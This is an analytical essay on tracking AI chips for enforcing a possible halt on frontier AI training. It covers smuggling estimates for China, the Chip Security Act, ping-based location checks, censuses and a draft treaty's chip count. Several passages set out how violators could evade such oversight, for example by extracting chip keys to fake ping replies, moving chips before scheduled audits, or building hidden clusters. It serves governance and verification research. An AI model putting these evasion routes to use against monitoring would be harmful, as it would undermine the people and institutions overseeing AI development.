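Tavenner's *Should We Track AI Chips?* (2026) says that smugglers took over 450,000 advanced AI chips into China in 2024 and 2025, but attributes this only to "one estimate". That figure almost certainly comes from Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), in which Isabel Juniewicz estimates a median of 466,000 chips. The newsletter ChinaTalk gives a similar figure of 452,000, but in H100-equivalents rather than individual chips.

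Juniewicz's 90% confidence interval runs from 211,000 to 1.09 million chips. In computing power, the median is 663,000 H100-equivalents, about 3% of the world's stock at the end of 2025, and the interval is 294,000 to 1.6 million.

Smuggled chips leave a legitimate supply chain and are then sold to buyers in China, so Juniewicz estimated the flow at both points. For the supply-chain estimate, she added up every publicly alleged case, which gave about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100-equivalents. She then adjusted the total down for allegations that may be false or exaggerated, and up for undetected smuggling.

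A rough version of the calculation shows how much depends on the second adjustment. Taking the midpoint of her range for each of the two largest cases reduces the 282,000 to about 190,000. If reports are 80% reliable and a quarter of all smuggling comes to light, the total is

190,000 × 0.8 / 0.25 = 608,000 H100-equivalents

Her full simulation gives a median of 530,000. The same calculation would give 1.5 million if only a tenth of smuggling were detected, and 190,000 if four-fifths were. The 25% detection rate is a guess, based partly on the rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud.

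Juniewicz made an estimate from sales in China by multiplying the number of sellers by the number of chips each one sells. She assumed that 38 to 150 sellers in 2024 each sold between about 200 and 12,000 chips a year, and added chips for buyers who arrange their own imports. This gives a median of 700,000 H100-equivalents. The two results are fairly close, but both intervals span a factor of about nine or ten, so they were almost certain to overlap.

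Juniewicz's seller model also borrows heavily from CNAS (2025), which estimated that about 140,000 chips were smuggled in 2024, with a range from 10,000 to several hundred thousand. Her estimate for that year is 169,000. The agreement is reassuring about the arithmetic but adds little independent evidence of how many chips were smuggled.

Customs records are a better check because they don't depend on who gets caught. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Epoch AI considers the gap consistent with smuggling. At about $31,000 a chip, the average in the largest criminal case, the $3.2 billion gap would buy roughly 100,000 chips. Two countries' trade statistics often disagree for innocent reasons, though, so the gap doesn't prove smuggling.

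Adding 3 percentage points for smuggled chips would raise Chinese companies' share of the world's AI computing power from just over 5% to between 8% and 9%, close to the 10% that customs and production records imply. Epoch AI (2026) added these chips to its ownership data only at the end of April.

A registry could list every chip at the factory and still have no record of where the diverted ones went. Juniewicz's median estimates are that smugglers took about 3% of the computing power sold worldwide in 2024 and nearly 4% in 2025. Both shares are well above the roughly 1% that a registry can lose at recent growth rates before its untracked remainder grows. A registry opened in January 2024 would have started with 1.6 million untracked H100-equivalents, and smuggling could have added up to 0.66 million by the end of 2025.

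These chips won't go out of use soon either. Juniewicz thinks about half of those smuggled in 2025 were Blackwells, which may well still be running in the early 2030s.

### What the court cases establish

Jacob Feldgoise, the researcher Tavenner interviewed, says that indictments and journalism have revealed over ten smuggling schemes, which together set a minimum for the total. Epoch AI treats the alleged total as neither a minimum nor a maximum, because courts have not yet tested most of the allegations and some of the chips may never have reached China. Epoch is still almost certain that the true figure is higher.

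A minimum based on court cases alone would be far lower. Two cases account for almost nine-tenths of the computing power allegedly diverted. In the larger one, US prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion of servers, or about 80,000 chips, through a front company. But the servers that the indictment explicitly says reached China, in April and May 2025, were worth only $510 million, or about 16,000 chips at the same average price.

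The other large case comes from Bloomberg's reporting on Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore. Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia GPUs, but Nvidia counted only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. The missing 50,000 may be in China or somewhere legal, and Juniewicz's model allows for anywhere from zero to 50,000 of them being in China. A registry with regular inspections could have revealed the gap sooner, but not where the missing chips were.

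The firmest figure in Epoch AI's list of cases is 1,776 H100s, which reached China according to a plea deal. The model's central estimate is more than 260 times as large, and implies that smuggling supplies a third of China's AI computing power. Smuggling would look trivial if we counted only what defendants have admitted. I think the model is much closer to the truth, since smugglers have no reason to confess before they are caught, but the size of the gap shows how little anyone knows about the total.

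### Scattered chips and concentrated chips

American companies design most of the AI chips sold abroad, but factories in other countries make them, and a chip may pass through a server manufacturer, a distributor and a reseller before it reaches its user. Feldgoise points out that a chip can be diverted at each of these sales. Selling the chips is legal inside China, so sellers there can advertise them.

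The Wall Street Journal found more than 70 distributors in 2024, and The New York Times found nearly 100 shops that claimed to sell the chips. One seller told the Times that companies ordered 200 or 300 chips at a time, and another described an order of 2,000. At 250 chips per order, selling all 466,000 chips would have taken almost 1,900 orders. The real number of orders is probably lower because some deals were much larger, but no authority has a list of the buyers.

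Unlike the chips diverted to China, most unregistered chips belong to a few large companies. According to Epoch AI, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle own over 70% of the world's AI computing power, and Google alone has about a quarter. A registry opened in January 2026 would have missed 20 million H100-equivalents, but roughly 14 million of them would have belonged to these five companies. They keep purchase records, publish accounts and run data centers that are visible in satellite images. An authority with legal power over them could find most of those chips by asking the companies.

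At the end of 2025, Elon Musk's company xAI had about as much computing power as smugglers had taken to China. Epoch AI estimates xAI's total at 600,000 to 700,000 H100-equivalents, of which about 550,000 were in two data centers in Memphis, Tennessee. Two teams of inspectors could have covered most of xAI's chips, but to find the smuggled ones they would have had to search a large country whose government might not let them in.

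However, the chips in Memphis would be far more useful to somebody who wanted to break a halt, because they are already connected, powered and cooled. Scattered chips are hard to find but also hard to use together, so an authority should worry most about chips that are both hidden and concentrated. A government that wanted a hidden cluster could buy up smuggled chips or seize them.

Chips can also move from the easy group to the hard one. If the five large companies sold a tenth of their 14 million unregistered H100-equivalents second-hand, they would put 1.4 million on the market, about twice as many as smugglers are estimated to have taken to China in two years, and all of those sales could be legal. The size of the easy group is therefore a reason to register its chips before their owners replace them.

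### How long a forbidden training run would take

An H100 can do about 10^15 operations a second in 16-bit arithmetic, a common number format for training. Chips in a real run spend much of their time waiting for data, so suppose they achieve 40% of that. In one day, an H100 then does

10^15 × 0.4 × 86,400 = 3.5 × 10^19 operations

and a training run of 10^26 operations needs

10^26 / (3.5 × 10^19) = 2.9 million chip-days

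where a chip-day is one H100 working for one day. A cluster of 100,000 H100s would finish in 29 days. One percent of a stock of 15 million, about the published total in January 2026, would need 19 days. One percent of the 53 million projected for the end of 2026 would need five and a half.

| Chips in one cluster (H100-equivalents) | Time for 10^25 operations | Time for 10^26 operations |
|---|---|---|
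| 250, a typical order from a Chinese seller | 3.2 years | 32 years |
| 2,000, a large order | 145 days | 4 years |
| 10,000, one alleged smuggling case | 29 days | 289 days |
| 100,000 | 3 days | 29 days |
| 663,000, all chips smuggled in 2024 and 2025 | 10 hours | 4 days |

These times are bounds, and the last row is not a realistic threat. Ordinary internet connections are far too slow to link the chips in a training run unless developers change the training method. Anyone using all the smuggled chips would have to gather them in one place, or in a few places joined by very fast links. At 1.5 kilowatts per chip, including cooling, a cluster of 100,000 H100s draws 150 megawatts, which is hard to hide.

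The calculation also leaves out breakdowns and the many experiments developers run before the final training run, both of which would reduce how much the chips could train. Using 8-bit arithmetic could increase that amount, because it can roughly double the speed of an H100, although it is harder to train with.

A longer training run helps a violator more than any of this. About 8,000 H100s could perform 10^26 operations in a year while drawing about 12 megawatts, as much as a fairly ordinary data center. Juniewicz's list includes an alleged diversion of about 10,000 H100s. If they all went to one buyer, that buyer could perform as many operations in less than ten months. In a halt that lasts for years, the size of the largest hidden cluster therefore matters more than the total number of hidden chips.

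### What 10^26 operations can buy

In December 2026, Anthropic revealed that most Claude models released that year, including some that set new performance records, took less than 10^26 operations to train (Radar Digital, *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's*, 2026). Kaplan disclosed this in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), a response to OpenAI's proposal that AI companies pace themselves by how well their models predict text.

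So 100,000 untracked H100s could in principle have trained one of these models in under a month. That assumes their owner had Anthropic's methods and data, which is a large assumption. Anthropic believes it trains more efficiently than its competitors, so somebody with ordinary methods would need more chips.

*backslashN's Shortform* (LessWrong, 2026) called the disclosure "really bad news" for international agreements that rely on verifying computing power. Vladimir Nesov replied that "most" leaves room for the largest Claude models to have used more. If Claude Fable 5 took 3 × 10^26 operations, as Nesov guesses, 100,000 H100s would need 87 days instead of 29. This makes the problem smaller, but a worthwhile halt would have to last much longer than 87 days.

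One response is to lower the limit. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish says the company has recommended since June 2026 that regulation of large developers start at 10^25 operations instead of 10^26, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). The lower limit works well for companies that report honestly, because it covers more of the capable models, but it is ten times as demanding for inspectors to enforce against cheats. About 800 H100s could reach 10^25 operations in a year, so if only a few large orders were missing from a registry, the untracked chips might be enough to break the halt.

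### Why old chips can train better models each year

A hidden cluster becomes more dangerous as training methods improve, because its owner can use any method that becomes public.

To measure how fast the methods improve, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined 179 models' results on 38 tests into a single capability scale. GPT-4 scores 1.60 on it and GPT-5 scores 2.65. They then assumed that

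capability = k × ln(training operations) + b

where k is the benefit of more computing power and b is the quality of the algorithms. From three families of Meta's Llama models, they estimated k at 0.168. Among the best models, b rose by about 0.297 a year. The number of operations needed for a given capability therefore fell each year by a factor of

e^(0.297 / 0.168) = 5.9

or about six. The uncertainty is very large, with estimates from 1 (no progress at all) to 50, mostly because three families of models are not enough to determine k well. Scher and Thiergart use an older estimate of about three.

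If the computation needed to train a given model falls by a factor of six each year, a model that takes 10^26 operations today would take 1.7 × 10^25 in a year and 2.8 × 10^24 in two years. A cluster of 10,000 H100s that needs 289 days to train it now would need 48 days next year and eight days the year after. At a factor of three, the cluster would need 32 days after two years. Scher and Thiergart conclude that monitoring must cover more computing power over time, or a lot from the start, to detect training up to a fixed level of capability.

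The same numbers show how little time an authority gains by finding some of the hidden chips. If it finds half of a violator's cluster, better algorithms make up for the loss after

ln 2 / ln 6 = 0.39 years

or less than five months. Finding 90% of the cluster gains about 15 months. At a factor of three, the gains are about seven and a half months and just over two years. That is still worth having, particularly if the halt is meant to buy time for safety research, but waiting for old chips to retire looks even less adequate than it did before.

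A small cluster may improve more slowly than this. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, explains that many new methods help large training runs much more than small ones. In his hypothetical example, a technique improves efficiency by a factor of 4 at 10^25 operations but only 1.1 at 10^20. A cluster of a few hundred chips may therefore gain little from methods that frontier developers designed for their own clusters. This argument applies less to a cluster of 10,000 chips, which can reach 10^25 operations in a month.

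Progress may also have sped up since Ho and colleagues collected their data. According to Radar Digital, the evaluation organization METR estimates that the ability of OpenAI's models to predict text has improved four to ten times as fast since the start of 2026 as it did from 2022 to 2025. Measured gains in what the models can do haven't sped up as much, and researchers disagree about why. McCandlish expects AI's growing role in research on algorithms to speed up progress even if training runs don't get much bigger.

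A violator might not have to train a model from the beginning either. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet were almost equally good at predicting text after the first stage of training, but they scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's capability index. The improvement came from later training, in which a model practices tasks and is rewarded for success. A violator who already had a good model's weights could use hidden chips for this later stage alone. A limit that counts only the operations in a new run would then miss most of the operations used to produce the model.

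### Would developers with more chips stay ahead?

As Shavit expected, frontier models normally improve faster than models trained on a fixed set of old chips. On Ho and colleagues' scale, the best models gain about 0.55 units a year, while better algorithms alone add about 0.3. At those rates, a developer with a fixed set of chips would take three and a half years to get from the level of GPT-4 to that of GPT-5, while frontier developers would take just under two.

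The hardware gap between a hidden cluster and the leading companies also grows quickly. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI had about 100,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2023 and 1.7 million at the end of 2025. A hidden cluster of 100,000 would have matched OpenAI's computing power at the end of 2023 but had only a seventeenth of it two years later. An older CNAS analysis had predicted that rising costs would leave only a few companies at the frontier, and that whatever they had achieved a few years earlier would spread rapidly.

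But a halt stops the frontier and leaves the violator free to continue. If the largest run before the halt used R times as many operations as the violator can manage, and better algorithms cut the requirement by a factor of A each year, the violator catches up after

ln R / ln A years

With R at 100 and A at 6, the violator catches up in 2.6 years. With A at 3, it takes 4.2 years. A violator with a tenth of the frontier's computing power, instead of a hundredth, catches up in half the time. After that, the violator's models are better than any legal model.

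Frontier developers can keep their lead if the halt allows some of them to continue under supervision. backslashN describes one such proposal, Plan A, which would publish new algorithms because monitors would be watching every cluster large enough to exploit them. The plan also relies on the supervised developers making enough progress before unmonitored chips become dangerous. If frontier models need less computing power than the plan assumes, those developers have less time, and publishing the algorithms helps anyone with hidden chips.

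Even in a complete halt, owners of registered chips could run far more copies of existing models than a violator could. That might be enough to defend against a hidden model about as capable as theirs, for example by finding and fixing security flaws before it can exploit them. It would help far less if the hidden model were much more capable, and not at all if the purpose of the halt is to stop anyone from building a model that people can't control.

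Limits on research would lower A, giving the authority more time. If they cut it from 6 to 1.5, a violator with a hundredth of the frontier's computing power would need more than 11 years to catch up, and most of today's chips should be out of service by then.

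## The Chip Security Act: a tracking rule for chips not yet exported

The Chip Security Act, a bill against the smuggling of AI chips to China, is the closest thing in US lawmaking to a registry of new chips. It would require companies to check that nobody has diverted the chips they export, and would let the Commerce Department keep a record of where each of those chips is and who uses it. Its sponsors want to enforce export controls, but an authority enforcing a halt would need the same kind of record.

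### What the bill would require

Representative Bill Huizenga, the House sponsor of the Chip Security Act, drafted a version in June 2026 for the annual defense bill. Huizenga's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026) covers AI chips and computers under certain export-control codes, mainly 3A090 and 4A090, if their makers design or market them for data centers. It exempts gaming cards, ordinary processors and network switches. The final wording, which came out in December, may differ in places.

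Commerce would have up to a year after the bill became law to impose the rule. From then on, a covered chip would need a "chip security mechanism" whenever someone exported it, moved it from one foreign country to another, or transferred it within one. A mechanism is any reliable way of checking whether someone has illegally diverted the chip to China or another country under a US arms embargo. Companies could use:

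- periodic audits or inventories at the buyer's site
- periodic statements by a US company, or another that Commerce trusts, that it can account for all its chips
- ping-based location verification, in which the chip answers signals from a trusted server
- other methods that Commerce considers good enough

Commerce could also require companies to report any sign of tampering and any chip whose mechanism failed to confirm that it was still in a permitted country.

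The provision closest to a registry is optional. Commerce "may" keep a record of the covered chips, including each one's location and current user, and may demand the information it needs from anyone who designs, makes, sells or distributes chips for export. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) calls for the record to be compulsory because it could later help verify a treaty. If Commerce never uses these powers, companies could satisfy the rule with audits and statements, and the government would still have no list of chips.

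The bill doesn't direct Commerce to apply the rule to chips in the United States. The rule also wouldn't cover chips already abroad while they stay in the same country with the same user. But it would cover old chips as well as new ones. If a cloud company in Virginia sold a five-year-old A100 to a buyer in Malaysia, that chip would need a mechanism just like a new one, and so would a chip that the Malaysian buyer later resold. Some old chips would therefore come under the rule as they changed hands, at least when the seller obeyed the law, but used chips sold by one American company to another would not.

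The bill gives Commerce no mandate to require kill switches, which would let someone disable a chip remotely, or location checks that need physical hardware changes. Commerce could waive the whole rule if it found, among other things, that the rule unduly burdened US competitiveness, but it would have to give Congress 30 days' notice and a quantitative justification.

### From May 2025 to the defense bill

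Senator Tom Cotton introduced the bill in May 2025, and eight House members introduced their version on May 15, according to Reuters' *U.S. lawmakers introduce bill to address AI chip smuggling* (2025). The original text, *Chip Security Act* (2025) from Rep. Huizenga's office, gave Commerce 180 days to require location verification on every covered chip. By July, a much looser redraft, the House Rules Committee's *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025), had added audits and company certifications as alternatives.

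Huizenga first tried to attach the bill to a defense bill in 2025, with a draft called *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–8* (Huizenga, 2025). That attempt evidently failed, because the House Foreign Affairs Committee was still working on the separate bill in March 2026, when it approved a new text 42–0. The Congressional Budget Office estimated that carrying out the bill would require about $12 million in federal spending through 2031 (CBO, *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act*, 2026).

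Huizenga's June version was weaker than the committee's March version, which Rehman quotes. The March text required mechanisms "to the maximum extent practicable" and made reporting suspect chips compulsory. The June text requires the mechanisms to be consistent with the recommendations of a study that Commerce would finish 210 days after the bill became law, and it leaves reporting up to Commerce.

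Events in late 2026 helped the bill. Congress was investigating Nvidia's dealings with Megaspeed, the Singapore cloud company with 50,000 missing GPUs. In 2025, Jensen Huang had said there was no evidence that AI chips were being diverted. But *Jensen Huang hearing* (Mollman and Feldman, 2026) reports that on December 3, 2026, he told the Senate Banking Committee he believed smugglers were moving computers with Nvidia's chips in them. Senators also asked him how many chips had gone to Megaspeed, which a record of exported chips would have shown. He couldn't or wouldn't tell them, according to *After Jensen Huang's Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (McGuire, 2026).

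Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026) reports that the committee's chairman, Tim Scott, backed a group of chip bills for the defense package that day. Five days later, a senior House Republican released the text of the defense bill. *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* (Shepardson and Freifeld, 2026) reports that the bill includes new requirements for businesses to track their chips, and that the House could vote on it within days. Tracking requirements for exported chips were therefore close to becoming law in December 2026, after a year and a half of amendments that had made them easier to meet.

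### How a ping limits where a chip can be

Ping-based location verification works because no signal can travel faster than light. A trusted server at a known location sends the chip a message. The chip signs it with a secret key stored in its hardware and sends it back. The signature identifies the chip, and the time the reply takes limits how far away the chip can be:

greatest possible distance = speed of light × reply time / 2

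The division by two accounts for the signal's round trip. Light covers 300 kilometers in a millisecond, so a chip that replies within 5 milliseconds is at most 750 kilometers away.

Suppose an exporter says a chip is in southern Malaysia, and a server in Singapore gets the chip's reply in 5 milliseconds. The Chinese island of Hainan is about 2,000 kilometers from Singapore, so a signal would need at least 13 milliseconds to get there and back. So the chip can't be in Hainan or anywhere on the Chinese mainland.

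The owner can delay a reply but can't make the signal travel faster, so a chip can seem farther away than it is, but not closer. A busy network could cause a slow reply as easily as a long distance could. Signals also travel through cables at about two-thirds of the speed of light, and the cables rarely run straight, so the servers have to be fairly close to the chips. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* cites an estimate from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, that the system would need 100 to 500 new servers at about $25,000 a year each. That comes to $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year, or at most the price of about 340 of Nvidia's B200s.

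Satellite positioning would be more precise, but Transformer points out that its signals don't get through data center walls and are easy to fake.

The ping is trustworthy only if the chip's key stays secret. If a smuggler could extract the key from a chip in China and copy it to a device in Malaysia, the device could answer pings in the chip's place. Tee and Happel, in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, consider this a real risk when an owner has physical access to the chip. They propose identifying each GPU by the characteristics of its hardware instead, and their prototype recognized GPUs with up to 100% accuracy. The tests were small, so they don't show how well fingerprinting would work on millions of chips.

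Showing that a chip isn't in China is also easier than showing which building it is in. IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips* separates the two problems and says that a solution to the easier one is probably worth adding to chips as soon as possible. It also mentions checking a chip's position against a registry, which an authority would want to do during a halt. A 750-kilometer radius is far too large for that. To place a chip within 15 kilometers, a nearby server would need a reply within a tenth of a millisecond, including the time the chip takes to compute its signature.

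A ping doesn't show who is using the chip or what for. IAPS's *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* treats location, user and use as three separate things to verify. A chip that is switched off or still in its box can't reply, so a missing reply could mean the chip is broken, in storage or held by a smuggler.

### CSET's comparison of the methods

In an October 2026 assessment, Jacob Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) compared five categories of methods for verifying a chip's location: physical inspections, mail-in inspections, video inspections, inventory management tools and geolocation. Geolocation includes pings, satellite positioning and estimates based on the networks a chip connects to.

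Feldgoise told Tavenner that an effective method has to be verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. Only physical inspections and pings met all four criteria. The other methods fell short on security, and some also fell short on accuracy or verifiability.

To choose between the two methods, the team simulated more than 10 million scenarios and estimated what each method would cost and how many diverted chips it would detect. Physical inspections never found more diverted chips per dollar than pings did. The result is therefore unlikely to depend on one favorable assumption, although all the scenarios share the same underlying model. CSET recommends a ping system with a small number of inspections, especially to follow up on suspicious results.

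Feldgoise also warned that pings have serious limitations. They would give investigators leads and raise smugglers' costs, but nobody can know how much smuggling those costs would deter. He thinks preventing all smuggling is impossible and enforcement should aim to detect and disrupt the large rings. That is a sensible goal for export controls, which can work fairly well even if some chips get through. A halt can tolerate fewer missed chips, because a single undetected cluster of 10,000 H100s could complete a large training run within a year.

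The bill accepts weaker evidence than CSET would. CSET wants the Bureau of Industry and Security to start by allowing any method that meets all four criteria, which currently means inspections or pings. Under the bill, a US company could instead state that it can account for its chips, if it kept secure control of them. An American cloud company with data centers abroad would probably choose that option because it is cheap. This may be good enough for a company with much to lose, but the government would be relying mainly on the company's own records.

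Rehman also objects to the audits, because "periodic" doesn't mean random. An owner who knows when the auditors are coming can move chips into the building before the count, or move incriminating equipment out. Nuclear inspectors avoid this by making some visits at short notice.

### Whether an update can bring in older chips

The H100 already has the hardware that pings require, so their spread doesn't depend on new chips replacing old ones. Erich Grunewald of IAPS told Transformer that modern GPUs can prove their identity cryptographically, and researchers have demonstrated location checks with H100s, using ordinary Google cloud servers as the trusted servers. James Petrie, a compute security expert, says that Nvidia's documentation shows the required key is already embedded in its processors. IAPS researchers estimate that the firmware update might cost less than $1 million to roll out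 and could take as little as six months. A major change to a chip's design usually takes two to three years.

Nvidia has also built something similar, Fleet Intelligence, which it announced in December 2025. The software lets customers monitor their chips across data centers. Nvidia confirmed to Reuters that it could indicate which country a chip was in but wouldn't discuss whether it could prevent smuggling, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Customers choose whether to use the software, so by itself it wouldn't expose a smuggler.

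The H100's generation, Hopper, was Nvidia's first with confidential computing, a set of security features that includes this kind of signed proof of identity. Blackwell has these features too. The A100 came earlier, so its owners might have to rely on audits. Hopper and Blackwell chips made up 10.3 million of the 16.5 million H100-equivalents sold from January 2022 to September 2025. An update for those two generations could have reached up to 62% of that computing power, including chips that owners had been running for years.

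This weakens the case for an early start. An authority could use an update to bring many unregistered chips into the registry within months, instead of waiting five to ten years for them to retire. A registry that opened in 2028 could therefore quickly add some of the chips it had missed.

However, the owner has to install the update. Amazon or Microsoft would probably do so if the law required it, but a smuggler would keep the old firmware unless the chip stopped working without the update, and the bill gives Commerce no mandate to require that. The update would therefore mostly reach chips whose owners an authority could find anyway. It would still narrow the search to chips that didn't respond, but only if the authority already had a list of the chips that should.

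The bill makes little use of this opportunity because its rule applies only when a chip is exported or changes hands abroad. It does favor methods that also work on older chips, since it gives Commerce no mandate to require hardware changes. Commerce could verify the location of chips exported earlier, because that power has no starting date, but its power to demand information covers chips that companies are now exporting or transferring.

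Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, plans to introduce a bill in 2027 that would go further by requiring a license to operate an advanced GPU, with a check before the chip could connect. That could make tracking much harder to refuse, at least for chips that can enforce the check.

### The dispute over the bill

The Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, opposed the bill in March 2026 and called its tracking mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Foster says that in private technical discussions, Nvidia's representatives reacted with "yeah, of course we can do this". His account is weak evidence by itself, because he wants the bill to pass, the representatives put nothing in writing, and Nvidia didn't respond to questions about it. The demonstration on H100s is stronger evidence because it shows that the basic method works, although checking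 a few chips whose owners cooperate is easier than checking millions whose owners may be trying to cheat.

In July 2025, the association and other industry groups asked for a technical feasibility review before any legislation. Huizenga's June text partly meets that request by requiring Commerce to study the options and their costs first. It also lets companies use audits instead of pings.

Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* argues that real-time tracking isn't feasible at scale and would need vast infrastructure. The IAPS estimate of a few hundred servers suggests otherwise, partly because the bill requires only a check on whether a chip has gone somewhere forbidden, not real-time tracking. The article's better objection is that a chip's location doesn't show who is using it. A GPU in Singapore could be serving an American company, or it could belong to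 a training cluster controlled by an intermediary with ties to China. A new export rule from November 2026 partly addresses this problem by prohibiting China from renting large quantities of chips that it isn't allowed to buy. Enforcing that rule requires information about users, which location pings can't provide.

Other critics worry about security. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress' Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* warns that location features could give attackers a new way into the systems that use the chips. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act* replies that the bill rules out requiring kill switches or anything else that would hinder a chip's functionality. That answers the fear that Congress is ordering a backdoor, but the new firmware could still have bugs. The risk is probably modest, because a ping needs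 only a signed reply and doesn't expose the data the chip is processing.

The commercial objection is harder to settle. In *Why would the US location track AI chips* (Marketplace, 2025), John Villasenor, a professor of engineering and law at UCLA, said that mandatory tracking could backfire if the goal is to keep America ahead in AI. Foreign buyers may distrust chips that report to an American server, and Chinese authorities have already questioned the security of Nvidia's chips. The Action Fund answers that tracking would let the US approve more exports, because officials could worry less about where the chips ended up. Buyers also have few alternatives for now, since Huawei's output is still tiny compared with Nvidia's. If tracking did push buyers toward Huawei, a future halt would also be harder to enforce, because those chips would be outside any US-led registry.

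### How much computing power the bill would cover

By a rough estimate from Epoch AI's customs and production records, the bill would cover between 18% and 24% of new computing power. About 72% of the computing power sold since 2022 has ended up in the United States, where the bill doesn't apply, and about 10% in China. The remaining 18% went to other countries, and nearly all of it would fall under the rule. Some of China's 10% would too, but not the roughly 4 points that are Huawei's chips. The estimate assumes that Commerce ignores chips that only pass through foreign factories on their way to American data centers.

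The table applies the earlier model, with sales growing 2.5-fold each year and chips lasting five years. It assumes that every exporter complies and that Commerce uses its power to keep a record. The last row shows the result if the rule also covered chips in the United States.

| Share of new computing power recorded | Coverage after 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18% | 11% | 15% | 17% |
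| 24% | 15% | 20% | 23% |
| 96% (all except Huawei's) | 58% | 81% | 91% |

If the bill were used as a registry for enforcing a halt, it would thus miss at least three-quarters of the world's computing power, however early it started. Most of what it missed would be in American data centers, where a US authority can demand records and send inspectors. The bill would cover chips that are harder for that authority to reach, so it could be useful alongside a domestic registration rule, which it doesn't provide.

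A domestic rule would also close a gap in the export controls. McGuire notes that US companies can sell AI chips to Chinese firms inside the United States without a license. Under the bill, tracking would begin only when someone exported those chips, and a smuggler wouldn't declare the export.

Even for chips abroad, a later start leaves more computing power outside the rule. If Congress had passed the original text in December 2025, the rule could have applied from June 2026, when the world had about 33 million H100-equivalents. If the bill becomes law in December 2026 and Commerce takes the full year, the rule will start in December 2027, when the total will be about 135 million at recent growth. At 24% of each total, the exported computing power outside the rule on its first day rises from about 8 million H100-equivalents to 32 million.

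Rehman wants the public to press Commerce to act well before the deadline. If Commerce finished in six months, about 20 million H100-equivalents abroad would fall outside the rule instead of 32 million. If IAPS is right about how quickly Nvidia could release the update, the technology wouldn't cause a delay, but Commerce would have to finish its study and write the rules in half the time.

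## Counting the chips already sold: can a later census make up for a late start?

A registry that records only new chips leaves out most of the chips in use if it opens shortly before a halt. An authority could instead take a census when it needs a list. If that census could find nearly every chip, governments would lose little by waiting.

### Why a census might find nearly everything

Aarne and Petrie proposed a census as part of their plan to equip AI chips with tamper-resistant hardware. They would use chipmakers' records and any existing government registries to count the chips that lack this hardware, then recall some of them to add it. They would also register fairly weak data-center chips, because a list costs little to keep and would let an authority extend its oversight later if those chips proved more dangerous than expected.

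They think a census could reach "very high coverage relatively easily" because a small number of multinational companies hold most of the chips in a limited number of large data centers, and because export controls already require companies to keep records.

The first reason is well supported, since Epoch AI estimates that five American companies own over 70% of the world's AI computing power. Rapid growth also helps, because it keeps most of the stock young, and most young chips are probably still with their first buyer.

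The second reason is weaker, because export rules don't cover domestic sales and most AI chips have ended up in the United States. This gap may not matter much, since the big American buyers need purchase records for their own accounting.

Aarne and Petrie concede that perfect coverage would be very difficult in practice. A government may be able to make companies under its control falsify their records, so no one could conclusively prove that there are no secret government data centers. They hope to reduce the unaccounted-for computing power to roughly the level of other marginal sources, such as gaming cards.

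Whether that is good enough depends on what the census is for. Aarne and Petrie argue that it will probably be enough to govern a frontier that keeps moving, where whoever has the most chips stays ahead. It is less reassuring during a halt, because a violator with a small share of the chips can eventually catch up.

### The draft treaty's 120-day count

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, which MIRI researchers published in November 2025, is designed for a halt and requires a much more thorough count. The researchers considered the objection that finding old chips isn't worth the trouble because new ones will soon outnumber them. They replied that the risk comes from the chips that remain untracked, whatever their share of the total.

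The treaty would apply to every "covered chip cluster", meaning any set of AI chips with more computing power or memory than 16 H100s. Chips belong to the same set if they are in one place, if the links between their servers carry more than 25 gigabits a second in total, or if they are networked to work on the same job. Three standard eight-chip H100 servers in one building would qualify. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect very few individuals.

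The number 16 comes from the treaty's training limits, which ban runs above 10^24 operations and require approval above 10^22. Sixteen H100s using 8-bit arithmetic at half their full speed would need about a week to reach the lower limit and two years to reach the higher one.

Each country would have to list its covered clusters and bring them into declared facilities within the 120 days. Large data centers could stay where they were, with the same owners, but under monitoring. Owners of small clusters might have to move their chips to a larger site and use them remotely. The list would give each chip's type, location and, where available, serial number. Countries would update it at least every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving any chips.

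Owners couldn't destroy broken or surplus chips without oversight, or sell the parts without permission, and the chips would count as working until the treaty's technical body certified their destruction. Governments could buy broken chips at a reduced price, which would give owners a reason to hand them over. With these certificates, inspectors could do a simple subtraction:

missing chips = chips sold − chips found − chips certified as destroyed

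Without certificates for scrapped chips, inspectors would have to guess how many chips are no longer working. Suppose a country's companies bought a million chips five years ago and inspectors now find 900,000. If 1% to 2% of chips fail each year, between 49,000 and 96,000 should have failed by now. That would leave between 4,000 and 51,000 working chips missing, and more careful counting wouldn't narrow the range. Certificates can't be issued for chips that owners have already scrapped, so there is a good case for introducing them well before a treaty.

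An appendix to the draft sets out a timetable for finding the clusters. The last column shows how long the smallest cluster in each row would take to reach the treaty's limit.

| Cluster size (H100-equivalents) | Registered by | Time to reach 10^24 operations |
|---|---|---|
| Over 10,000 | Day 1 | 1.2 days |
| Over 1,000 | Day 10 | 12 days |
| Over 100 | Day 100 | 117 days |
| Over 16 | Year 2 | 2 years |

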